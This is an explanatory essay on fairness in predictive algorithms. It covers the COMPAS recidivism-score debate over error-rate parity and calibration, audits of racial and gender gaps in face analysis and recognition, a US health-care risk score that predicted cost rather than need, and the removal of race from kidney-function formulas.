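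Equalising error rates can also require treating similar people differently. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimate that if 25% were the best risk threshold for detention in Broward, the best way to equalise false positive rates would be to use thresholds of 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. (Their text reverses the two figures, but their explanation makes sense only in this order.) A white defendant with a 20% risk would then stay in jail, while a Black defendant with a 30% risk would be released. They add that the more lenient threshold could harm Black communities, since most victims of violent crime know their attacker.

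A court could equalize false positive rates by making its predictions worse. A common measure of accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. In a model that Corbett-Davies and Goel built from the Broward data, this was 76% for Black defendants. They blurred the scores by giving groups of low-risk and high-risk Black defendants the same average score. The false positive rates became equal only when accuracy had fallen to 57%, close to the 50% of random guessing. The court would then have detained Black defendants largely by chance rather than because they were the most dangerous.

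These examples make a strong case against using error-rate parity as a design target, but they do not show that the burden on Black defendants is acceptable. Corbett-Davies and Goel allow that detention may harm some people, such as single parents, more than others, and that this could justify different thresholds. Their argument for a single threshold also depends on accurate estimates of risk.

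### Coins and people

Brian Hedden, the philosopher who considers calibration necessary for fairness, went further and argued that a perfectly fair prediction can have unequal error rates. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, he imagines giving each person a random weighted coin, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and then assigning each person at random to one of two rooms. The obvious way to predict whose coin will land heads is to use the label as the score and predict heads whenever it is above 0.5.

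Hedden chooses the coins below and supposes that they land exactly as often as their labels suggest. Heads counts as the positive outcome.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Base rate | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| PPV | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

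The coins of the people in Room B are harder to predict, but nobody has treated those people unfairly. The method still fails error-rate parity, even though the base rates are equal. It also fails predictive parity, the norm that Northpointe used to defend COMPAS. Of the eleven statistical norms that Hedden considers, the method meets only calibration. He concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness, though failing one may still be a sign that something is wrong.

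Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that the example relies on an unusual kind of prediction. Someone can learn how a particular coin is weighted by tossing it many times, but a court cannot release the same defendant repeatedly, so it has to estimate the risk from the records of similar people. Viganò and colleagues think that judging defendants by other people's records conflicts with their claim to be treated as individuals, and that such predictions may therefore have to meet extra conditions, possibly including error-rate parity.

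Their reply weakens Hedden's argument but does not establish the opposite conclusion. They also have to answer a second version of his example, which starts with any calibrated prediction about real people, such as whether they will reoffend, and divides those people at random between two rooms. The error rates may again differ between the rooms, and it is still hard to see how the method has wronged anyone because of the room they are in.

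The second version still assigns people to rooms at random, and race is not like a random room assignment. Hedden agrees that race has a history of oppression and affects both what people do and what the data record about them. He thinks the example needs only to show that an algorithm can be fair without equal error rates. Other philosophers think the history changes what fairness requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Lazar and Stone that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it at reasonable cost. Grant points out that a poor person who will not reoffend may have no way to show it, because living in a poor neighbourhood counts as evidence against them. No one in Hedden's rooms has this problem, since every coin is correctly labelled.

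### The limits of calibration

The case for calibration is that applying a single cutoff to miscalibrated scores amounts to setting different thresholds for different groups, as Robert Long, another philosopher, argues in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020). An example would be detaining Black defendants at a score of 6 but white defendants only at 8, which would be unfair whatever the base rates were.

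By this standard, COMPAS did treat women in Broward unfairly. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. A judge who detained everyone with a score of 7 or more would therefore have been stricter with women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but ProPublica reported that Broward did not use it.

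COMPAS was approximately calibrated by race but miscalibrated by gender, which makes it harder to say what calibration guarantees to any one person. If a Black woman scores 7, that score is about right for Black defendants as a group but too high for women as a group. Such cases illustrate Hu's (2024) objection in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that calibration by race does not show that race is the right group to use when interpreting an individual's score. Hu sees the same problem in other attempts to draw conclusions about individuals from group statistics.

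Calibration can also hide deliberate discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants only by postcode and ignores their income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated. But if Black applicants mostly live in postcodes with high default rates, the bank can turn nearly all of them away, including many it would have accepted had it looked at their finances. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, doubts that calibration is necessary for fairness. People do not usually regard a lack of calibration in hiring as unfair bias, and he finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different.

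### Arrests are not crimes

Both sides of this dispute measured reoffending by new arrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol. Most crimes lead to no arrest. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. Some defendants whom ProPublica counted as false positives may therefore have committed crimes that the police never connected to them. If the police catch offenders from one group more often, the comparison between groups will also be wrong.

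A hypothetical example shows how little the fairness norms help when arrests stand in for crimes. Suppose 400 of 1,000 defendants in each of two districts commit a new crime. The police arrest half of the offenders in the first district and three-quarters in the second, where there are more patrols, so the records show 200 reoffenders in the first and 300 in the second. A tool that predicted these arrests perfectly would be calibrated and would have no false positives or false negatives when measured against the records. But it would flag 50% of the actual offenders in the first district and 75% in the second. Perfect prediction is one of the exceptions to the impossibility theorems, but it means perfect prediction of the label, which here is arrest.

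How much this matters depends on the type of crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite evidence that Black and Hispanic people who commit drug offences are much more likely to be arrested than white people who do the same. Arrests for violent crime seem less biased, because their racial distribution is similar to that in victims' reports and in surveys that ask people about their own offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore suggest predicting arrests for violent crime instead of all arrests.

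Violent offences are rarer than other offences and hard to predict. ProPublica found that only 20% of the people COMPAS rated as likely to commit a violent crime were later arrested for one. As with the general score, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to be false positives. ProPublica and Northpointe argued mainly about the general score, which covers misdemeanours as well as felonies and so includes the arrests most open to bias.

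The same distortion can affect the inputs. If two people have sold drugs equally often, the one who is policed more heavily will have more past arrests and may get a higher score. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain that if the label is accurate, a model that knows each person's race can learn to give past drug arrests less weight for Black defendants. This remedy doesn't work if the label has the same bias.

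### Detention and the judge's decision

Fairness norms compare groups, so they place no limit on how many people a court detains. A court that detained every defendant would satisfy error-rate parity, with a false positive rate of 100% and a false negative rate of zero in every group. The risk threshold for detention matters more to many defendants than either norm does. If a court detains people with at least a 25% risk of committing a violent crime, three out of four people at that threshold would not have committed one.

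A risk score does not show that detention is the right response. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that if a court knows a defendant has a 20% chance of committing a violent crime, it could offer rehabilitation instead. They also note that detention may make people more likely to offend. Federal probation officers use another tool, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, to decide who needs more support and supervision, so Chouldechova's calculation about longer sentences does not apply to it. Ben Green has since argued that changing the response to a prediction is one part of escaping the impossibility result. Hedden, defending fair algorithms, similarly writes that if the unfairness lies in society or in how courts use a score, the best remedy may be criminal justice reform or reparations rather than a different score.

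Finally, COMPAS flags defendants, but judges decide whom to detain. ProPublica compared scores with later arrests, so its 45% is the share of Black defendants without a new arrest whom COMPAS flagged, not the share whom judges detained. Judges may add a disparity of their own. Albright found that they overrode lenient bail recommendations more often for Black defendants. Judges may also correct a disparity, and Corbett-Davies and Goel mention anecdotal reports of judges who mentally lower women's scores because they know the tool overstates women's risk.

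Without the scores, judges would have to estimate the risk themselves. Chouldechova cites a large body of research in which statistical tools tended to be more accurate than professional judgement, and she warns against abandoning the tools because of bad headlines. Greater accuracy would not by itself make decisions fairer. To find out whether COMPAS helped or harmed Black defendants in Broward, researchers would have to compare whom judges detained with the scores to whom they would have detained without them.

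## Face analysis and the norm of equal accuracy

People could check COMPAS's predictions only against arrest records, which may themselves be biased. A program that judges from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman is easier to check, because the tester usually knows the answer. A developer can also improve it for one group without making it worse for another. Critics held such programs to the norm of equal accuracy, which requires a program to be right equally often for every group. If D is the program's answer, Y the correct answer and G the person's group, then P(D = Y | G = g) must be the same for every group g.

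### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru 2018) tested three commercial programs that classify faces by gender. Lighter-skinned people made up 80% of one existing collection of test photographs and 86% of another, so a program could do well on either while often failing on darker-skinned women.

Buolamwini and Gebru built their own dataset from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because those parliaments had many women and because skin colour differs greatly between the African and European countries. They recorded skin type instead of race, since racial categories vary between countries and people in the same category can look very different. A dermatologist classified each face by the six skin types of the Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers called the first three "lighter" and the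 rest "darker". They determined each person's gender from names, titles such as Mr and Ms, and appearance.

In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. The table gives the share of each group that the program misclassified. (The paper calls these figures 1 minus the positive predictive value, but the group figures add up to the totals only if they are shares of people misclassified.)

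| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker-skinned people | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter-skinned people | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

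Every program did worst on darker-skinned women. They made up 21% of the collection but accounted for more than 60% of each program's errors.

The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the South African portraits alone, which were consistent and showed members with a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's program made no mistakes on men or lighter-skinned women, but it misclassified 24% of darker-skinned women. Image quality is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. Skin colour may not be the whole cause either, because darker skin may accompany face shapes or styles of dress that were rare in the training data. None of the companies disclosed its training data.

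### Intersectionality

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw coined the term "intersectionality" for the way forms of oppression such as racism and sexism combine in people's lives. Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, summarises her view that the discrimination Black women face is more than the racism Black men face plus the sexism white women face. In one of Crenshaw's examples, domestic violence services designed around white middle-class women did not address what kept many women of colour from leaving, such as poverty, biased employers and a lack of help in their own language.

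*Gender Shades* shows a similar pattern. Microsoft's error rate was zero for lighter-skinned men, 1.7% for lighter-skinned women and 6.0% for darker-skinned men. For darker-skinned women it was 20.8%, compared with the 7.7% that would result if the effects of gender and skin type simply added up.

Separate tests for skin type and gender would have missed this. Face++ misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women but only 0.7% of darker-skinned men, its lowest error rate for any group. Its error rate for darker-skinned people overall was 16.5%, which on its own would wrongly suggest that it had trouble with dark skin in general.

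A system can even pass separate tests for gender and race perfectly and still exclude a whole group. Kong quotes an example from Kearns and colleagues, who imagined a program that accepts every Black man, every white woman and nobody else. If the four groups are the same size, the program accepts half of each gender and half of each race, but no Black women. Kearns and colleagues call this "fairness gerrymandering".

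### The companies' response

The researchers sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, two months before the study became public. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and found that all three had released new versions, with error rates for darker-skinned women 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower. Overall error rates had fallen too, so the companies had not achieved this by making their programs worse for other people. Microsoft's new version misclassified fewer than 2% of darker-skinned women, though IBM's still misclassified about 17%.

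Raji and Buolamwini also tested programs from two companies that *Gender Shades* had not named. Amazon's program misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women, and the program from Kairos, a smaller firm, misclassified 22.5%. This suggests that public criticism had pushed the named companies to act, but doesn't prove it, because nobody had measured the other two in 2017. The results also come from a single set of formal portraits, and a program that does well on those may do worse on other pictures.

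### From classifying faces to recognising them

Gender classification is a different task from face recognition, which tries to establish who someone is. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) complained that people were citing *Gender Shades* against face recognition, which it had not tested. They work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, and they tested 189 face recognition algorithms on 18 million photographs of 8.5 million people.

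A face recognition algorithm turns each photograph into a list of numbers, compares two lists and produces a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the system declares a match. A false positive is a match between pictures of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two pictures of the same person. Some systems compare one picture with another, as when a phone checks its owner's face. Others search a database for a face.

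In one-to-one comparisons, Grother and colleagues found that false negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, while false positive rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100. False positive rates were highest for people from East Africa, West Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. They were also two to five times higher for women than for men. Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, so training data may partly explain the differences, though the study did not investigate causes.

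Database searches had a similar problem. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reported that Black women had higher rates of false positives when NIST searched 1.6 million FBI mugshots. But some algorithms showed no such gap, and these were among the most accurate.

Equal accuracy is too vague a norm for face recognition because it does not specify which error rate should be equal. In NIST's mugshot tests, Black people had the lowest false negative rates but higher false positive rates than white people. A false negative when unlocking a phone means the user has to try again, whereas a false positive in a police search can lead to a false accusation.

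*The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, drew a more favourable conclusion from the same data. At thresholds that gave white men a false positive rate of 0.01%, more than half of the 17 most accurate one-to-one algorithms had rates of 0.03% or lower for Black men, Asian men and white women. These rates are low, but they are still up to three times the rate for white men, and even low rates can produce many false positives when a system searches a large database.

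NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* shows how. Suppose an algorithm compares a new face with N photographs of other people, and each comparison has an independent chance f of a false match. The chance of at least one false match is:

1 − (1 − f)^N, which is close to N × f when N × f is small

NIST imagines a database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, in which women match only women and men match only men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 for women and 1 in 10 million for men. About 18% of searches for women who are not in the database would produce a false match, compared with 0.8% for men, even though the database contains four times as many men. This calculation does not fit every algorithm, since some adjust their scores to the database or do not compare the searched face with every face in it.

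### The newest results

Face recognition has since become much more accurate, but large relative gaps between groups remain. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists, summarises NIST's results. Between 2020 and 2025, the error rate in one-to-one tests on good photographs fell by two-thirds. But among the ten best algorithms in March 2025, false positives were on average about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as common for women as for men. The best algorithm falsely matched West African women over 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50.

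The figure of 358 probably overstates the typical gap, because it compares the extremes among many small groups and because some apparent false matches may be photographs filed under the wrong name. The chief scientist of one face recognition company told FAS that in practice he saw a racial gap of a factor of about 1.5. But NIST used good photographs, and FAS cites some evidence that gaps widen when recognition is harder, as with surveillance footage.

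Developers can reduce these gaps. FAS found that some leading developers had greatly reduced theirs in successive versions, while others had let them grow. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false positives occur even with excellent photographs, and underrepresentation of a group in the training data can make them more common. In guidance updated in December 2025, NIST advised operators to set the threshold to limit false positives for the group that has the most. This protects that group, but the system will miss more genuine matches.

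### More accurate surveillance

Powles and Nissenbaum warned that reducing errors on women of colour could make them easier to surveil. The Chinese government, for example, has used face recognition widely to monitor the Uyghur minority, and software that recognised Uyghur faces as accurately as others would make that monitoring more effective. Buolamwini and Gebru saw a related problem in the United States, citing an investigation of 100 police departments that found Black people were more likely than others to be stopped by the police and subjected to face recognition searches.

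Equal error rates would not prevent unequal harm in these conditions. NIST calculates the number of false matches from the false match rate, the people searched for and the people in the database. Suppose, with invented figures, that the false match rate is 1 in 10 million for everyone and that people match only members of their own group. The database holds 100,000 people from Group A and 300,000 from Group B. Police search for 1,000 people from Group A and 3,000 from Group B, none of whom is in it. The expected numbers of false matches are:

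Group A: 1,000 × 100,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 10

Group B: 3,000 × 300,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 90

An algorithm ten times as accurate would reduce these to 1 and 9. That would spare 90 people a false match, most of them in Group B, but Group B would still have nine times as many false matches as Group A.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

Face recognition software wrongly matched a poor-quality surveillance photograph to a picture of Robert Williams, a Black man, and Detroit police arrested him for theft. "My daughters can't unsee me being handcuffed and put into a police car," he said later. FAS notes that a person would struggle to tell from the two pictures whether they showed the same man.

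An accuracy target might not have helped him. Police have traditionally set their systems to return a fixed number of candidates, such as the 50 closest faces, no matter how weak the resemblance. If the culprit is not in the database, all 50 are false positives, whatever the culprit's race. Grother and colleagues therefore consider gaps in an algorithm's false positive rates immaterial in this setting; what matters is how officers treat the list.

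Williams and Detroit reached a settlement in 2024 that restricted police use of face recognition instead of setting an accuracy target. Limits on use can protect the people on a candidate list even if the software is equally accurate for every group.

Other cases also point to police conduct. FAS counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after software matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police held her for a carjacking, although footage showed the suspect was not pregnant.

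Still, misidentification is a harm in itself, and better software would prevent some of it. When the culprit is in the database, a more accurate algorithm is more likely to rank that person first. Accuracy also matters where people act on a match immediately. From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters, and one false match led to the search of an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators found more false matches in shops that served mainly Black and Asian communities, and they banned the company from using the technology in its shops for five years. But Rite Aid had also installed the technology mainly in non-white areas, so equal error rates would not have spread the false accusations evenly.

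Defenders of audits can also point to restrictions that went beyond the norm of equal accuracy. Amazon shareholders cited *Gender Shades* when they asked the company to stop selling face recognition to police. In June 2020, IBM left the market, Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell to police until a federal law regulated the technology. All three acted during mass protests over racial injustice, so the audits were at most one cause. Microsoft had also almost closed the gap in its gender classifier two years earlier, which suggests that the debate had shifted from unequal accuracy to whether police should have the technology. These restrictions were voluntary, and other companies, such as Clearview, continued to supply the police.

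### Two genders and a billion groups

*Gender Shades* tested combinations of skin type and gender, but it had to use the companies' gender categories. All three programs could output only "male" or "female", and none of the companies explained whether these labels referred to gender identity or biological sex. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged that such labels were reductive and left out transgender identities. Such programs have no correct label for people who are neither men nor women, so a test of accuracy cannot include these people.

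Kong describes the effect of such categories at airports, using an account by Sasha Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary and trans. Before each scan, a security officer selects "male" or "female", and the scanner compares the passenger's body with what it treats as normal for that choice. Costanza-Chock's body triggers an alarm either way. Equalising false alarm rates between men and women would not solve this, and the system cannot compare the rate for nonbinary passengers because it has no category for them.

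Adding categories also makes many groups too small to measure. With n yes-or-no attributes there are 2^n possible groups, so 30 attributes produce more than a billion, most with few members or none. Even the South African check in *Gender Shades* included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so a single mistake would have changed their error rate by almost four percentage points. If testers consider only groups large enough to measure, they may leave out people who are rare in the data because of the oppression they face. Kong regards this as another form of fairness gerrymandering.

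Kong mainly objects that splitting groups ever more finely misses the point of intersectionality. Crenshaw was concerned with how racism and sexism work together, which error rates do not explain. Kong suggests that face datasets contained few Black women because the low-paid workers who collected the pictures treated white people and men as typical, and because technology companies employed few people who would notice. Equalising the error rates would not change those conditions.

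Equal rates can also preserve an existing imbalance. Kong imagines a philosophy department that receives applications from 30 white men and 3 Black women. If it admits a third of each group, it takes ten white men and one Black woman, and philosophy remains overwhelmingly white and male. Kong would allow the department to admit two or all three of the Black women. Kong calls correcting unequal statistics "weak" fairness and using algorithms to challenge oppression "strong" fairness.

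The problem of endless groups is more serious for a definition of fairness than for an audit, because an auditor can find a failure without testing a billion groups. Buolamwini and Gebru chose their four groups partly because cameras are often set up for lighter skin and because existing datasets contained few darker-skinned women. Kong's attention to power could help auditors decide which groups to test next, and Kong accepts that equalising results between subgroups is a step forward. But Microsoft came close to equal accuracy for all four groups in 2018 without making its program any more useful to nonbinary people or settling what its customers should be allowed to do with it.

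## A health-care risk score that predicted cost instead of need

US hospitals used a risk score to choose patients for extra care. The score predicted medical spending about equally well for Black and white patients, but hospitals treated it as a guide to who was most ill. Making the score more accurate would not have fixed this problem, although the makers of face-analysis programs had reduced bias that way. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) explained the problem in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, published in *Science*.

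### What the score decided

Many US hospitals run programmes for patients with complex health needs. Dedicated nurses coordinate these patients' care, and primary care doctors keep extra appointments for them. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals try to pick the patients who will benefit most, and they assume these are the patients with the greatest needs. They use commercial algorithms to find these patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

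Obermeyer and colleagues studied one of the most widely used algorithms at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients between 2013 and 2015. The researchers could work out why the score was biased because they had the algorithm's inputs, label and scores, along with records of the patients' later health and spending. ProPublica's reporters, by contrast, never saw how Northpointe calculated COMPAS scores.

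### Sicker at the same score

The researchers counted each patient's active chronic illnesses. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 and white patients had 3.8. Test results also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure, and higher blood pressure and cholesterol. Using earlier medical studies, Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the gap in diabetes severity alone implied a 30% difference in death rates.

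A test of demographic parity would have been misleading. Black patients made up 12% of the sample but 18% of those who qualified automatically, so the score appeared to favour them. But they were also sicker, with an average of 1.9 chronic illnesses compared with 1.2 for white patients. A score that ranked people by illness would have selected even more Black patients.

### How an accurate score went wrong

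The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, which listed each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, treatments, medicines and costs. Its developers had left out race. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year.

Predicting cost was a reasonable choice in some ways. Sicker people usually need more care, and one aim of the programmes was to save money. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. But spending depends on the care people receive, which may be less than they need. Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than the care of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Less of the money went on surgery and specialists, and more on emergency visits and dialysis.

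Suppose Carol, who is white, and Denise, who is Black, both have diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney disease. Carol sees her specialists regularly, and her care will cost $8,000 next year. Denise's employer won't give her time off for appointments, so her care will cost only $6,000. The model correctly predicts both costs. It isn't given either woman's race, but Denise's claims show few specialist visits and low spending. If the programme enrols everyone with a predicted cost of at least $7,000, Carol gets a nurse and Denise does not, although they have the same illnesses.

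To test the score for calibration, an auditor would compare Denise with white patients whose predicted cost was also $6,000. Those patients go on to cost $6,000, so the score passes. But Denise has four chronic illnesses, one more than those patients typically have.

In symbols, let C be a patient's spending next year and H the number of chronic illnesses. S and G are the score and the group, as before, and E means the average. Calibration for cost requires that, for every score s:

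E(C | S = s, G = Black) = E(C | S = s, G = white)

Calibration for need requires:

E(H | S = s, G = Black) = E(H | S = s, G = white)

The hospital's score roughly met the first condition. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average spending was $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The score failed the second condition, as the gap of one chronic illness at the 97th percentile shows. Better predictions of spending would not have helped, because Denise was going to cost less than Carol. Even adding social information to the inputs, such as Denise's working hours, could simply have strengthened the model's prediction that she would cost little.

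### Changing the label

To estimate how much the disparity mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers then trained three algorithms of their own that differed only in the label. The table shows the patients each algorithm placed at or above the 97th percentile. "Avoidable cost" means spending on emergency visits and hospital stays.

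| Label | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The selected group also accounted for more of the illness, though less of the spending. None of the three algorithms came close to the simulated share of 46.5%, partly because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, while an algorithm has to predict them.

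Doctors had done little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random among those with the same scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients from its own national data. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then trained the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost, using the same inputs and training method. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to develop the new prediction target further and include it in a future version of the algorithm.

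This case is among the strongest arguments for repairing a biased system from within. The researchers identified the cause, and the fix didn't require a separate threshold for each race. Hospitals already recorded patients' illnesses, which gave developers a better label than cost, whereas courts have no such alternative to rearrest. The lesson is also easy to teach. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* uses the case to prompt developers to check whether their label is a suitable proxy for patients' needs.

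The new label may still be biased, because a count of diagnosed illnesses leaves out those that doctors have missed. According to *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, doctors have disproportionately failed to diagnose lung disease in Black patients. An algorithm that learned from those diagnoses would still underestimate some Black patients' needs.

### Why less was spent on Black patients

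Changing the algorithm's label does not address the reasons Black patients received less care. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several. Even people with insurance may struggle to reach a clinic, take time off work or find child care, and Black patients face these problems more often because they are more likely to be poor. Doctors may also treat Black patients differently. Studies have found that doctors perceive them differently in traits such as intelligence and pain tolerance. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor.

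Some of this could improve for patients who get into the programme. A nurse might help Denise arrange appointments around her job. But only 3% of patients qualify automatically, and if the number of places is fixed, giving one to a sicker Black patient means someone else loses it. Denise's employer would still refuse to give her time off, and Black patients outside the programme would gain nothing.

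Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus, who helped propose counterfactual fairness, opened their article *The long road to fairer algorithms* (2020) with this case. They favour better models but warned that when race influences almost all the data, an algorithm may "paper over a system that needs fundamental change".

Ruha Benjamin, the sociologist who coined "the New Jim Code", made a sharper criticism in a commentary that Science published alongside the study. She praised the researchers for showing how an apparently harmless choice of label could threaten lives, but objected to how they described the cause. "Black patients do not 'cost less,' so much as they are valued less," she wrote. Obermeyer and colleagues had mentioned that Black patients trust the health system less, partly because of the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated. Benjamin replied that the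 real problem was the medical industry's lack of trustworthiness. She added that even the name "Tuskegee study" hides that the US Public Health Service ran it.

Benjamin imagined a different version of a real case to show how past discrimination can enter a neutral-looking score. Henrietta Lacks, a Black mother of five, went to Johns Hopkins Hospital in 1951 with cancer, and staff admitted her to a segregated ward. In Benjamin's version, nobody considers her race, and the hospital uses a tool that predicts the cost of care. Because hospitals have spent little on Black patients, the tool underestimates how much attention Lacks needs. The staff send her home, and by the time she returns, the cancer has advanced too far. She dies, as she did in reality.

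The study's data can't show how much of the spending gap came from doctors valuing Black patients less and how much from obstacles such as transport. Benjamin might answer that racism also produces those obstacles, since she blames structural racism as well as individual prejudice. She is right that the score depended on unequal spending. If hospitals spent the same on equally ill Black and white patients, a score calibrated for cost would not be biased in this way. But this is no reason to keep cost as the label until spending becomes equal, and Benjamin does not suggest that it is.

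She proposed building tools that measure how institutions put people at risk, instead of only scoring individuals. The $1,801 gap is close to such a measure. A hospital could calculate the same figure for each of its clinics and ask those with the largest gaps to explain them.

### A kidney formula that included race

Developers had left race out of the cost score, but doctors used several formulas that openly included it. One of them calculated a patient's estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which indicates how fast the kidneys clear waste from the blood. A healthy adult under 60 usually has an eGFR above 90. Patients below 15 eventually need regular dialysis or a transplant.

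The formula relies on creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, trace the race term to a 1999 equation that raised every Black patient's result by 21%. Its creators justified this by claiming that Black people had more muscle on average, which Obayemi and colleagues call a misconception. Later equations raised the result by 16% or 8%. Pranav Garimella, the American Kidney Fund's chief medical officer, told HCPLive (2026) that laboratories typically reported two figures for each test, one for Black patients and one for everyone else.

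The higher figure could delay a transplant. People on the US waiting list start building up waiting time when their eGFR falls to 20 or they begin dialysis, and those who have waited longer generally get a kidney sooner. Suppose a white patient has an eGFR of 18 and is building up waiting time. Under the 1999 equation, a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same creatinine level would have an eGFR of about 21.8 (18 × 1.21), too high to start. The Black patient's eGFR would reach 20 only when the same test results would give a white patient an eGFR of about 16.5 (20 ÷ 1.21).

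In 2020, two kidney organisations set up a task force to review the race term. Some people saw removing it as an unscientific concession to racial justice campaigners, while others thought it had been unscientific to sort patients into Black and non-Black in the first place. The task force recommended an equation without race in 2021, and the national transplant network's ban on race-based estimates took effect in July 2022. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that more and more institutions and branches of medicine are giving up tools that take race into account.

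Removing race from the eGFR equation lowers the estimate for Black patients. This can help a patient get a kidney transplant, but it can also make it harder for the same patient to get a full dose of chemotherapy, because doctors use eGFR to decide whether patients can safely take certain drugs. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a study of 340 Black patients in early cancer drug trials. When researchers removed the race term, the number who would have needed a changed dose or been ineligible for treatment rose by 61% to 163%, depending on the drug.

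### Giving back lost time

The 2022 ban did not help Black patients already on the waiting list. If the old formula had delayed the start of someone's waiting time by two years, that person remained two years behind. In December 2022, the network's board considered a remedy, which Poff (2022) sets out in *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate (eGFR)*. Every transplant centre would have to search its Black patients' records for evidence that they should have qualified sooner, then apply for the missing time. The board approved the policy, which took effect in January 2023 and gave centres a year to finish the work.

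To qualify, a patient needed an old test result that would have been above 20 with the race term and at or below 20 without it. For example, a patient whose result changed from 22 to 19 qualified, but one whose result changed from 14 to 11 did not, because both results were below 20. The network considered giving everyone the same credit but decided to return the exact time each person had lost. It had planned to make the searches voluntary, but required them after many people asked for this during a public consultation.

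The hardest question was whether to include patients who had qualified by starting dialysis. Some committee members wanted to leave them out because doctors might have referred them late, which can happen to patients of any race. Others replied that the race term could have caused the late referral. The network included these patients if they had a test showing that the race term had made a difference.

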